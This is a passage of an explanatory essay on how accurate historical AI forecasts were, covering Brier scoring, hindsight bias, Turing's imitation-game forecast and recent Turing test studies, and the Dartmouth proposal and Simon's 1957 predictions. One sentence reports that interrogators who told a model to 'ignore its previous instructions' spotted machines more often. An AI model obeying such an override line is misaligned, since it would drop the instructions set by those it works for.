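# Historical forecasts about artificial intelligence: how accurate they were and whether they count as science

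## What an AI forecast is and how it can be scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) are statements about what machines will be able to do, and often about when. Researchers have published them since 1950, before the field had a name. They expected machines to play championship chess, prove theorems, translate, hold a conversation and eventually match people at intellectual work in general. Critics predicted in response that progress would stall or that machines would never do some of these things. Many of the forecast dates have passed. Some of the events happened decades late, and people still disagree about whether others have happened.

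People often cite past missed deadlines as a reason to doubt new AI forecasts. Whether the record supports that doubt depends on how one scores it, which is harder than checking whether events happened by the predicted date. A prior question is whether the most sweeping claims count as science at all.

### Four types of prediction

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains what we expect of the future, with or without a date. For example, the law of conservation of energy predicts that any perpetual-motion machine anyone builds will fail. The paper assembles 95 dated forecasts for analysis and sorts predictions about AI into four types.

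Timelines and outcome predictions specify a milestone and usually a date. A timeline forecast is a claim that a given AI capability will exist by or around a given date. For example, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, according to Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

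A scenario describes what would follow if certain conditions held. The British mathematician I. J. Good offered one in 1959. He wrote that once someone had designed a good enough machine, people could have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow in which machines took over all the problems of science and technology.

A plan is a forecast of what will happen if somebody carries it out. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) classifies the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop as a plan. The workshop's organisers thought ten carefully chosen scientists, working together for two months, could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language or to improve themselves.

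The last type, issues and metastatements, covers obstacles that AI faces and claims about the field as a whole, including claims that something is impossible. Armstrong and colleagues put the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique of AI in this category. Dreyfus argued that AI research kept repeating a cycle of early success, lofty claims and unexpected difficulty, and that computers could not cope with the ambiguity of human language.

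Sorting forecasts by type is useful because each type can fail in a different way. A timeline forecast fails if its date passes without the predicted event. Good's scenario cannot fail until somebody builds the ultraintelligent machine it assumes, so the absence of an intelligence explosion in 1980 was no evidence against it. A plan is tested only if somebody tries it, as the Dartmouth group did. A claim like Dreyfus's has no date, so testing it requires asking what researchers would have found if it were false.

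Actual forecasts often mix these types. In the same 1959 report, Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or 13 to 30 years, which gives a range of roughly 1972 to 1989. The guess applied only if such a brain was built within a century, which Good thought "odds on". These few lines contain a scenario, a range of dates and a rough probability, which need to be scored separately.

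Some claims need rewriting before anyone can check them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but not prove. Since the argument puts no limit on how well a machine might perform, it is unclear what observation would count against it. Armstrong and Sotala replace it with the weaker claim that self-reference will be a problem the builders of advanced AI have to deal with. This version is testable and more likely to be true, but it rules out much less, and Lucas might well have rejected it. Whoever rewrites a claim can also cheat by strengthening an opponent's claim or weakening a friend's. It seems fairest to treat the result as evidence about the new wording, and only as weak evidence for or against the original author.

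### Resolution criteria

A resolution criterion is the observable condition that decides whether a forecast came true. Simon's chess forecast comes close to having one, since a match against the reigning champion would settle it. Most old forecasts are less specific. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* contrasts a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone with the measurements can check, with a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the same year. It is unclear whether a program that did well only on IQ tests would count as such a machine, or whether a strong chess program would.

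The best-known case is another forecast by Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". The wording is ambiguous, though people usually quote it as a forecast of human-level AI, a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. "Any work" could mean that for each job there is some machine that can do it, or that one machine can do every job. "Capable" could mean in a laboratory at any expense, or at a price an employer would pay. It is also unclear whether the machine has to match an average worker or the best one.

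Looking at who actually does the work doesn't test the forecast either. In the passage around the quotation, which Muehlhauser reprints, Simon expected people to keep many jobs for economic reasons even after machines became technically able to do them. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face service work. A building site full of human drivers in 1980 would therefore have fit his prediction.

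The forecast was false in 1980 on every reading, but its vagueness makes it hard to say how late it was. Open Philanthropy (2016) points out that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on some list, it will probably be vastly better than people at most of the others. The date when machines can do "any work" is the date when they can do the hardest job the judge chooses to include, and two reasonable judges could put it many years apart.

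Even a precisely worded forecast may be impossible to verify. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) started with 761 forecasts on technology, population, energy and similar subjects, all specific enough to assess, but could verify only 435. One forecast from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two available sources for the actual number disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

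### Probabilities, the Brier score and calibration

Simon did not say how sure he was of his chess forecast. This omission is typical, and it is serious because a forecaster's score should depend on how confident they were. If half of someone's forecasts come true, that is a poor result if they were 90% sure of each, but a respectable one if they were 50% sure.

Where forecasters do state probabilities, the standard measure of accuracy comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that weather forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. In its modern form the Brier score is

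$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and zero is perfect.

Suppose that in 1957 one person had put a 90% chance on a computer chess champion by the end of 1967, and another had put 50% on it. The deadline passes with no such computer. The first scores $(0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.81$ and the second $(0.5 - 0)^2 = 0.25$. Had the computer arrived in time, the first would have scored 0.01 and the second 0.25 again. Boldness gains 0.24 when it is right and costs 0.56 when it is wrong, so saying 90% instead of 50% pays off on average only if the true chance is above 70%. (Brier's original formula also counts the probability given to the event not happening, which doubles every figure. On that scale the 0.81 is 1.62.)

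The score rewards honesty for a reason that takes one line of algebra. If the true chance of an event is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $q = p$. The second term is the unpredictability of the event itself, so a low score may show only that the forecaster chose easy questions. Brier dealt with this by comparing forecasters to a baseline. In the paper's example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, while forecasting 30% every time, the actual frequency of rain, would have scored 0.42. Old AI forecasts usually have no such baseline; for example, nobody in 1957 polled informed people about when a computer would win at chess.

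Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 90% likely, about nine in ten happen. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given a chance of 80% or more.

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster who gave a probability. A perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 90% will miss at least one of them about 65% of the time. Five or more misses would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that is about one in 600. A probability given for a one-off event is even harder to refute. The absence of a nuclear war in the 1960s, for example, rules out only an estimate of 100%. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, asks who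 could refute a person claiming that such a war had had a 7% chance, or a 98.6% chance.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000, and wrote that they "would probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates. A panel of eight experts later judged about 45 of the 100 accurate. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, interprets this as extreme overconfidence. If Kahn and Wiener thought each item was 90% likely, their Brier score was about 0.45. They would have had a better score, 0.25, if they had given every item a 50% chance.

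That "if" matters somewhat, since Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they gave a second list of "less likely" items probabilities of up to about 83%, so those for the main list were presumably higher. Accuracy also varied a good deal around the average. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), the source of the panel's verdicts, found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct.

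Most early AI forecasts contain far less information to score. In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. Nobody built one in that time. Good's wording implies a probability above 50%, so the forecast's score is above 0.25, but we can only guess how far above.

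### Three verdicts on a late forecast

In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. Simon had predicted that this would take ten years, and it took forty. His forecast can accurately be described as wrong, as wrong by a factor of four, or as right about what would happen but wrong about when.

The first verdict, wrong at the deadline, matters most to anyone who acted on the date, such as a funder who expected results by 1967. It is also the hardest of the three to dispute afterwards and the only one that can go into a Brier score. But a forecast that missed by a month gets the same verdict as one that missed by a century. Mullins softened this by allowing an error of 30% of the forecast's span in either direction. Simon's forecast would then have counted as correct for any year from 1964 to 1970, but it still clearly missed.

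Measuring the error as a factor is useful for correcting the next forecast, because an error of thirty years matters much more on a ten-year forecast than on a hundred-year one. Good's "multiplied or divided by" shows that at least one early forecaster thought about uncertainty this way. But nobody can compute the factor until the event happens. An average over the forecasts that have come true leaves out those still pending, including the most overdue, so it will understate how late such forecasts tend to run. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the forecasts examined are not a fair sample of those made.

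The third verdict concerns whether a thing is possible. If a critic had said that no machine would ever beat a champion, the 1997 result settled that dispute in Simon's favour, even though it came thirty years late. There is some reason to treat predicting whether something will happen and predicting when as separate skills. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at the first and quantitative methods at the second. But this verdict is a weak defence of a forecaster, because a forecast that machines will do something can never be proved wrong if it has no date. Forecasters who made the date the main point of their claim should not be allowed to drop it later.

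### Forecasts that are not yet due

A forecast for 2040 cannot be scored as right or wrong in 2026, however likely or unlikely it looks, so careful scorers leave such forecasts out. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 111 questions on AI progress that it had commissioned in 2019, and calculated accuracy using only the 69 that had been resolved unambiguously. Open Philanthropy (2022) reports that the organisation's staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring.

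A forecast that something will happen *by* 2040 can come true in 2026 but cannot fail before 2040. A tally that counts early successes and leaves out the forecasts still pending will therefore make the forecasters look more accurate than they are. It is safer to group forecasts by deadline and score each group only after its deadline has passed.

### Hindsight bias

Anyone judging an old forecast already knows how things turned out. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, describe the resulting error as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before the event. In the experiment that made this bias famous, Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory 33.8% on average, while those told that the British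 had won gave it 57.2%. Students told, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those not told the result. People asked to answer as if they did not know the outcome still overestimated what they would have known.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication catalogue, lists one successful replication, with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The general phenomenon has much broader support, from more than 800 papers by Roese and Vohs's count.

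Hindsight makes the failed optimists in AI forecasting look foolish and the vindicated critics look obviously right. Armstrong and colleagues try to judge both as a reader of the time would have. The Dartmouth organisers were among the leading experts on what computers could do, and their plan broke the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus had no background in the field. A careful reader would have trusted the Dartmouth organisers over Dreyfus, although their forecast turned out to be mostly wrong.

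Forecasters are prone to the same bias, because people tend to remember their own predictions as better than they were. Armstrong and colleagues therefore judge a forecast by its published wording and set aside the forecaster's later explanations.

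## Turing's 1950 forecast about the imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing published one of the earliest and best-known AI forecasts in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). It includes numbers, a rough date and a description of the experiment that would settle it, which is more than most later forecasters offered. People still disagree about whether and when it came true.

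### What Turing predicted

Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. In the original version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's place. Later in his paper, the machine plays against a man instead of a woman. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) lists this as one of several variations. In the version now called the Turing test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine and tries to pick out the person.

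Turing believed that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits to play the imitation game well. He defined this as leaving an average interrogator with at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine therefore had to fool the interrogator at least 30% of the time, compared with 50% if the interrogator simply guessed.

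*Who are you?* (2026) points out that the 70% figure is part of Turing's forecast, not his test. To pass Turing's test, a machine must fool interrogators as often as a man pretending to be a woman does. Copeland's (2004) introduction to the paper also treats the man-woman game as the baseline for scoring the machine. It is unclear how much the distinction matters, because the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* (1999) that judges of the man-woman game seem to be right about 70% of the time. If so, a machine that fulfilled the forecast would also pass the test. Modern experimenters mostly skip the man-woman game and test whether interrogators do better than chance.

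Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted".

Turing sounded much more cautious in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952. He said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred", according to the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. She concludes it is a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. The two statements are compatible if the 1950 one describes partial success in a short conversation and the 1952 one describes the full test.

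Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from "waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment described". Some scholars nevertheless doubt that he meant anyone to run the game at all. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) interprets it as a device for illustrating an argument, and *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) also denies that Turing presented it as a practical experiment. They may be right about the role of the game in the paper, but the forecast can still be checked against what happened.

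### The storage figure

A capacity of $10^9$ binary digits is 125 megabytes, about 6,000 times what the Manchester computer of 1950 could hold. Personal computers with roughly that much main memory became common around 2000, according to *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009). Gray called Turing's technology forecast "astonishingly accurate, if a little pessimistic".

This praise is for the easier half of the claim. Turing was mainly estimating how much storage the game would need, and he assumed that engineers could supply it. Contemporary estimates of the brain's capacity ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end, guessed that most of this capacity held visual memories, and said he would be surprised if the game needed more than $10^9$. For comparison, he put the text of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that.

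The programs that have since played the game best are far larger. One of them, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. At 16 binary digits each, they need about 6,500 times the storage Turing estimated. This counts against his estimate but doesn't refute it, because somebody may yet build a much smaller program that plays as well.

Turing was more accurate about how such a program might be made. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years could produce about $10^9$ digits if they threw nothing away. He wanted a faster method and suggested building a simple "child" machine and teaching it, partly through rewards and punishments. Today's large language models learn from huge amounts of text and then from feedback, which is much closer to teaching a child machine than to having sixty people write rules.

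### Contests up to 2014

No program is known to have met the 70% mark by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest for conversational programs, was still unclaimed in 2009. A program called Elbot held the record at that time, having convinced 3 of 12 interrogators (25%) that it was human. One more interrogator would have taken it past the 30% that Turing's forecast requires, but with so few judges the result is weak evidence either way.

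In June 2014 the organisers of an event at the Royal Society in London announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, after it convinced a third of the judges that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for poor English and gaps in its knowledge. The organisers said they had carefully followed Turing's design. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) accepts that the format came close to the original, but doubts that this was the demonstration of a thinking machine that Turing had in mind. Proudfoot denies that the program passed.

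The complaint about the persona seems weak, since Turing said in 1952 that the machine could use "all sorts of tricks" to seem human. A better objection is that the organisers treated his forecast as a pass mark. A program that judges correctly identify two times out of three is easy to tell from a person. But Turing forecast no more than that, so Eugene Goostman arguably fulfilled the forecast, about fourteen years late.

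### Controlled tests in 2025 and 2026

Much better evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; preprint 2025). Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed messages to a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human and explained why. The study produced 1,023 games.

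Some of the language models received only background information about the game and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators correctly picked the human. Turing's forecast holds if this share is 70% or less.

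| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 with the persona to be human in 73% of its games overall, more often than they chose the real people. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with 205 new Prolific participants. Interrogators correctly picked the human in 41% of games against the newer GPT-5 and 44% against LLaMa, both with the persona, and in 83% of games against ELIZA.

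A test in Finland in May 2026 used longer games, which had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026, in *Cultural Competence in Context*). The researchers expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. They had the model write its own persona so that its success would depend less on their own skill. Of the 36 final judgements, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

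The judges' main mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They gave this reason in 23 of their intermediate judgements, and only two of those were right. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way, so judges may have been somewhat better than chance, but even the top of that range is below Turing's 70%. The software also told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length, which may have helped it.

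Machines do worse in some other formats. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges correctly classified about 84% of those involving a machine. This result has no bearing on Turing's forecast, because he specified typed messages so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. Earlier language models also did much worse in the typed game than recent ones. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests in which interrogators identified the earlier models more than 90% of the time.

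### How the verdict depends on the reading

If "about fifty years" means by 2000, Turing's forecast failed. Mullins's 30% margin would extend the deadline to 2015, late enough to include Eugene Goostman. If only controlled experiments count, the forecast was not met until 2025, 1.5 times as long as Turing predicted. That is a much smaller error than in Simon's chess forecast, which took four times as long as predicted.

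The choice of pass rate matters even more. At 50%, only the models with a persona passed in both of Jones and Bergen's five-minute studies. Turing's 70% standard is so low that ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, nearly met it. ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games against Prolific participants and needed only two more wins. It uses far less than $10^9$ binary digits, so Turing's storage estimate may be about right for the modest performance he forecast, but much too low for a machine that people cannot tell from a human. ELIZA's result also suggests that a good chatbot in 2000 might have met the 70% standard with a large enough group of inattentive judges.

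The results in the table depend on who was judging. Without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa met Turing's mark with Prolific participants but narrowly missed it with students, who could ask about campus life and may have been better at the game. Both groups were ordinary people, as Turing's "average interrogator" requires, and nobody knows how well specialists would do. Knowing more about language models did not make Jones and Bergen's interrogators more accurate, but the few who typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions did unusually well. A trained panel might therefore still identify these models quite reliably.

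Longer questioning has so far made less difference than one might expect. The results at fifteen minutes, and in the Finnish games, make it hard to argue that the models passed only because the interrogators ran out of time. They also count against Turing's 1952 statement, because interrogators could ask whatever they liked and machines still stood a very good chance, more than 25 years before the end of the 100 years he had allowed. On this reading, Turing was too optimistic in 1950 and too pessimistic two years later. One could defend the 1952 statement by requiring expert judges and many hours of questioning, but Turing's reported words don't mention either.

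### Talk of thinking machines and the AI effect

The forecast about language is harder to score because Turing gave no way to measure it. A survey would be the natural method, although he had called it absurd to settle whether machines think by a "Gallup poll". By 2000 people did say that a slow computer was "thinking", but mostly as a figure of speech, and anyone who meant it seriously could expect an argument. Copeland wrote in 2004 that debate over the test "still rages", and it hasn't ended since. The forecast was therefore not fulfilled by its date, and it is doubtful whether it has been fulfilled even now.

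One possible reason is the "AI effect", the tendency to stop counting an ability as a sign of intelligence once a machine has it. Turing expected the use of words to shift in the machines' favour as they improved, but if the AI effect is real, improvement also shifts usage against them. Reactions to the 2025 result fit this pattern. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* argued against saying that AI had passed until it did so under further conditions. Bergen himself said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the result "forces us to rethink what it measures".

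The reply is that people learned something about the test by seeing machines pass it. *Learning to Play* (2026) argues that the test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a human, not whether it behaves intelligently. For example, a machine that does long sums instantly and correctly reveals that it is a machine. Turing was aware of this, and in one of his sample exchanges the player takes 30 seconds to add two numbers and gets the answer wrong.

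Jones and Bergen's data give this reply considerable support. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something were unusually likely to be right. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although it is vastly more capable at almost any intellectual task. Jones and Bergen resist the conclusion that the models won by superficial tricks alone, since a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. But this defends the test as a measure of how human a machine seems, which they largely accept is what it measures.

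Whether a critic is moving the goalposts depends on what they said beforehand. In 1956 the AI pioneers Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a machine could in principle pass the test by looking up every reply in an enormous table, without anything we would call thinking. Copeland answers that no real machine could store or search such a table, and that Turing only needed his criterion to work for real machines. Whoever is right, a critic who shared Shannon and McCarthy's doubts before 2025 can consistently dismiss the recent results. Someone who treated the game as decisive until a machine won it would need to explain why they changed their mind. Neither position affects the score of the 70% forecast, which was only about how often interrogators would be right.

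## The Dartmouth plan and Simon and Newell's four predictions

Turing forecast fifty years ahead. The Americans who founded AI as a research field later in the 1950s set much shorter deadlines. The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop gave themselves one summer, and Herbert Simon said in 1957 that his four predictions would come true within ten years.

### What the Dartmouth organisers proposed

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy was a young mathematician there, and Marvin Minsky, at Harvard, had built a machine that simulated learning by nerve cells. The other two organisers were Nathaniel Rochester, who had helped design IBM's 701 computer, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information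 theory.

The proposal conjectures that every feature of intelligence can "in principle" be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it, but it gives no date for this. For that summer, it promises a significant advance on at least one of four problems: language, abstraction, self-improvement and the kinds of problems then reserved for humans. The organisers didn't say they expected to build a thinking machine by September, though merging the two claims can give that impression.

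The Dartmouth organisers listed seven topics, some much better developed than others. Shannon and McCarthy already had partial results on measuring the size of a calculation, which matters because trying every possible answer in turn is too slow to be practical. The organisers admitted that nobody had precisely formulated their main idea about language or worked out examples. They wrote little about self-improvement beyond saying that some schemes existed and deserved study.

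The organisers also wrote that computers of the time might be too slow and small to simulate many higher functions of the brain, but that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of them. The IBM 701 had 73,728 binary digits of memory, about 1/14,000 of what Turing thought the imitation game might need. The organisers seem to have badly underestimated the hardware problem, given the size of the programs that now play that game well.

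### The summer of 1956

In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled asking the foundation for $15,000 and getting $7,500, and doubted that the group spent even that. He thought the timing did more damage, because the money came through in December, when most of the people he wanted already had plans for the summer.

The workshop ran from about 18 June to 17 August, according to Grace Solomonoff, in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. Ray Solomonoff, a participant who took detailed notes, listed twenty people who came. Only he, McCarthy and Minsky stayed throughout, and between three and about eight people attended on a given day. The group never found a joint project. When McCarthy asked the others on 7 August about working on chess together, Rochester was willing if nothing better turned up, Shannon doubted that it had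 much to do with AI, and Minsky was "very much against" it and preferred geometry.

Fifty years later, in *The Dartmouth Workshop*, McCarthy said the main reason was that the participants all had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". The stars of the summer were Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell, who came for only a few days. They presented a program that proved theorems in logic, but they had started it well before the workshop.

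Some useful work did begin there. Minsky suggested that a program could prove geometry theorems more efficiently if it checked statements against a diagram and ignored any that were false in it. Rochester took the idea back to IBM, where Herbert Gelernter had a working geometry prover by 1959. McCarthy borrowed a way of organising data from Newell and Simon and developed it into Lisp, a programming language he proposed in 1958. Ray Solomonoff wrote his first report on how a machine could learn by induction, but he noted that the summer project "wasn't very suggestive" and that one thing he had got from it was an idea of how poor most thinking in the field was.

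### How good a plan it was

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the organisers' predictions were very wrong, because every task they mentioned turned out to be much harder than they claimed and was still unfinished in 2014. This seems a little unfair, since the organisers promised only an advance on at least one of the four problems, not the completion of all of them. A generous judge could count Gelernter's prover as such an advance, although it came three years late.

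Another, weaker defence is that the plan was never properly tested, because the group never worked together. But the plan included persuading ten independent researchers to drop their own projects for two months, and the organisers should have foreseen how hard that would be. A few more weeks of cooperation in 1956 would probably have made no difference to the larger problems, such as getting machines to use language well, which took more than sixty years and vastly bigger computers.

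Armstrong and colleagues suggest that these researchers were so confident because they had a long record of turning complicated problems into simple models that worked, and the problems of AI looked similar. Computers were already doing arithmetic that only very skilled people could do. Nobody had yet noticed the pattern now called Moravec's paradox, that many things people find easy, such as seeing and walking, are hard for computers, and vice versa. So there was no obvious reason to expect that parsing an English sentence would be harder than calculating a table of logarithms.

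There were also reasons for doubt in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, and the early successes of formal models might have been the easy ones. Armstrong and colleagues mention both, but still think the plan would have seemed ideal if it had been worded with more uncertainty. Robert Morison, the Rockefeller official who dealt with the grant request, was less impressed at the time. He called the grant "a modest gamble" and told the organisers that the new field was "still difficult to grasp very clearly". Morison was director of biological and medical research and no expert on computers, but he had to decide whether to fund the project, and he approved half the money requested.

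The schedule was probably the weakest part of the proposal. A reader commenting on *AI prediction case study 1*, the online version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, compares the proposal to an estimate for an industrial project, since it specifies the scope, staff and time. People who make such estimates often fit them to the available budget and deadline when they should work up from the size of the job. The proposal's history supports this. McCarthy got the idea of a summer study from a reputedly successful defence project at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The proposal doesn't explain why two months would be enough for AI, and the obvious explanation is that professors are free for only about that long in summer.

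### Simon's 1957 talk

Fifteen months after the workshop, on 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the text as joint work under the title *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon told the audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's important decisions are not well structured. The goal may be vague, or the task may be to find the right words for a policy on sick leave. People handle such problems with heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Simon said that computers could now use heuristics too.

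The best evidence was the Logic Theorist, the program that he and Newell had written with the programmer Cliff Shaw and shown at Dartmouth. It looked for proofs by trial and error. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, one of its heuristics was to compare the current state of the problem with the goal and choose steps that reduced the difference. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics, according to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*. For theorem 2.85, it found a better proof than the one its inventors expected.

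The other evidence was weaker. In the passages reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Simon mentioned a program that had learned to distinguish the letter A from a round figure, and a computer that designed small electric motors. He said that one computer played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and that several knew "the rudiments of chess". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, using what Simon believed was the counterpoint of the Renaissance composer Palestrina, and a competent judge had told him that the result was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his listeners that successful examples were "still very few".

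On this basis he made four predictions for the next ten years, so their deadline was November 1967. The table shows when each came true under a lenient and a strict reading.

| Prediction | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be the world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 1976 | 2026 |
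| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1962 | 1990s at the earliest |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | About 1980 | Not met |

Simon also said that "in a visible future" machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, but he did give one for his later forecast about "any work that a man can do".

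### World chess champion

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 settled this prediction. The mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* points out that the match was not for the world title, but this hardly matters, because Simon had allowed for the possibility that the rules would keep computers out. His exemption does not make the forecast correct in 1967, however, when the best chess programs were playing amateurs and were too weak to become champion whatever the rules.

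Forty years is the fair figure, but looser versions of the prediction give different figures. *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short item on encyclopedia.com, says Simon predicted that a computer would beat a grandmaster. That happened in tournament play in 1988, 31 years after the forecast, when the computer Deep Thought defeated Bent Larsen.

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that learned from experience and eventually played better than he did. In 1965 the world checkers champion, W. F. Hellman, played it by correspondence and won all four games. This was a bad sign for Simon's chess forecast, which had only two years left, because checkers is much simpler than chess. That same year, Dreyfus cited the slow progress of chess programs in his attack on the field.

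Deep Blue also won in a way that fits Simon's argument rather badly. He expected heuristics to let a computer play well while examining few positions, as people do, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second. Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019) calls this brute force and contrasts it with the general ability to formulate and solve new problems, which Simon thought was coming. The contrast isn't complete, since Deep Blue relied on heuristics to judge how good a position was. But the result is much stronger evidence for Simon's belief that machines would win at chess than for his theory of how they would do it.

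### An important new theorem

Scoring the second prediction requires deciding what counts as important, what counts as new, and how much of the work the computer must do. A reasonable test of importance is whether mathematicians had been trying to settle the question before a computer did. "New" should mean that nobody had proved the theorem before, which rules out the Logic Theorist's improved proof of theorem 2.85.

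One candidate appeared before the deadline, in the mid-1960s, when an interactive program called SAM helped settle a small open question in lattice theory, a branch of algebra. The result was new, but few people would call it important, and a mathematician guided the program.

The first candidate of undoubted importance came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The question had been open since 1852. They reduced the problem to almost 2,000 configurations and had a computer check them. The computer was essential to the proof because no person could have done the checking by hand. But Appel and Haken devised the strategy, so it would be odd to say that the computer discovered the theorem.

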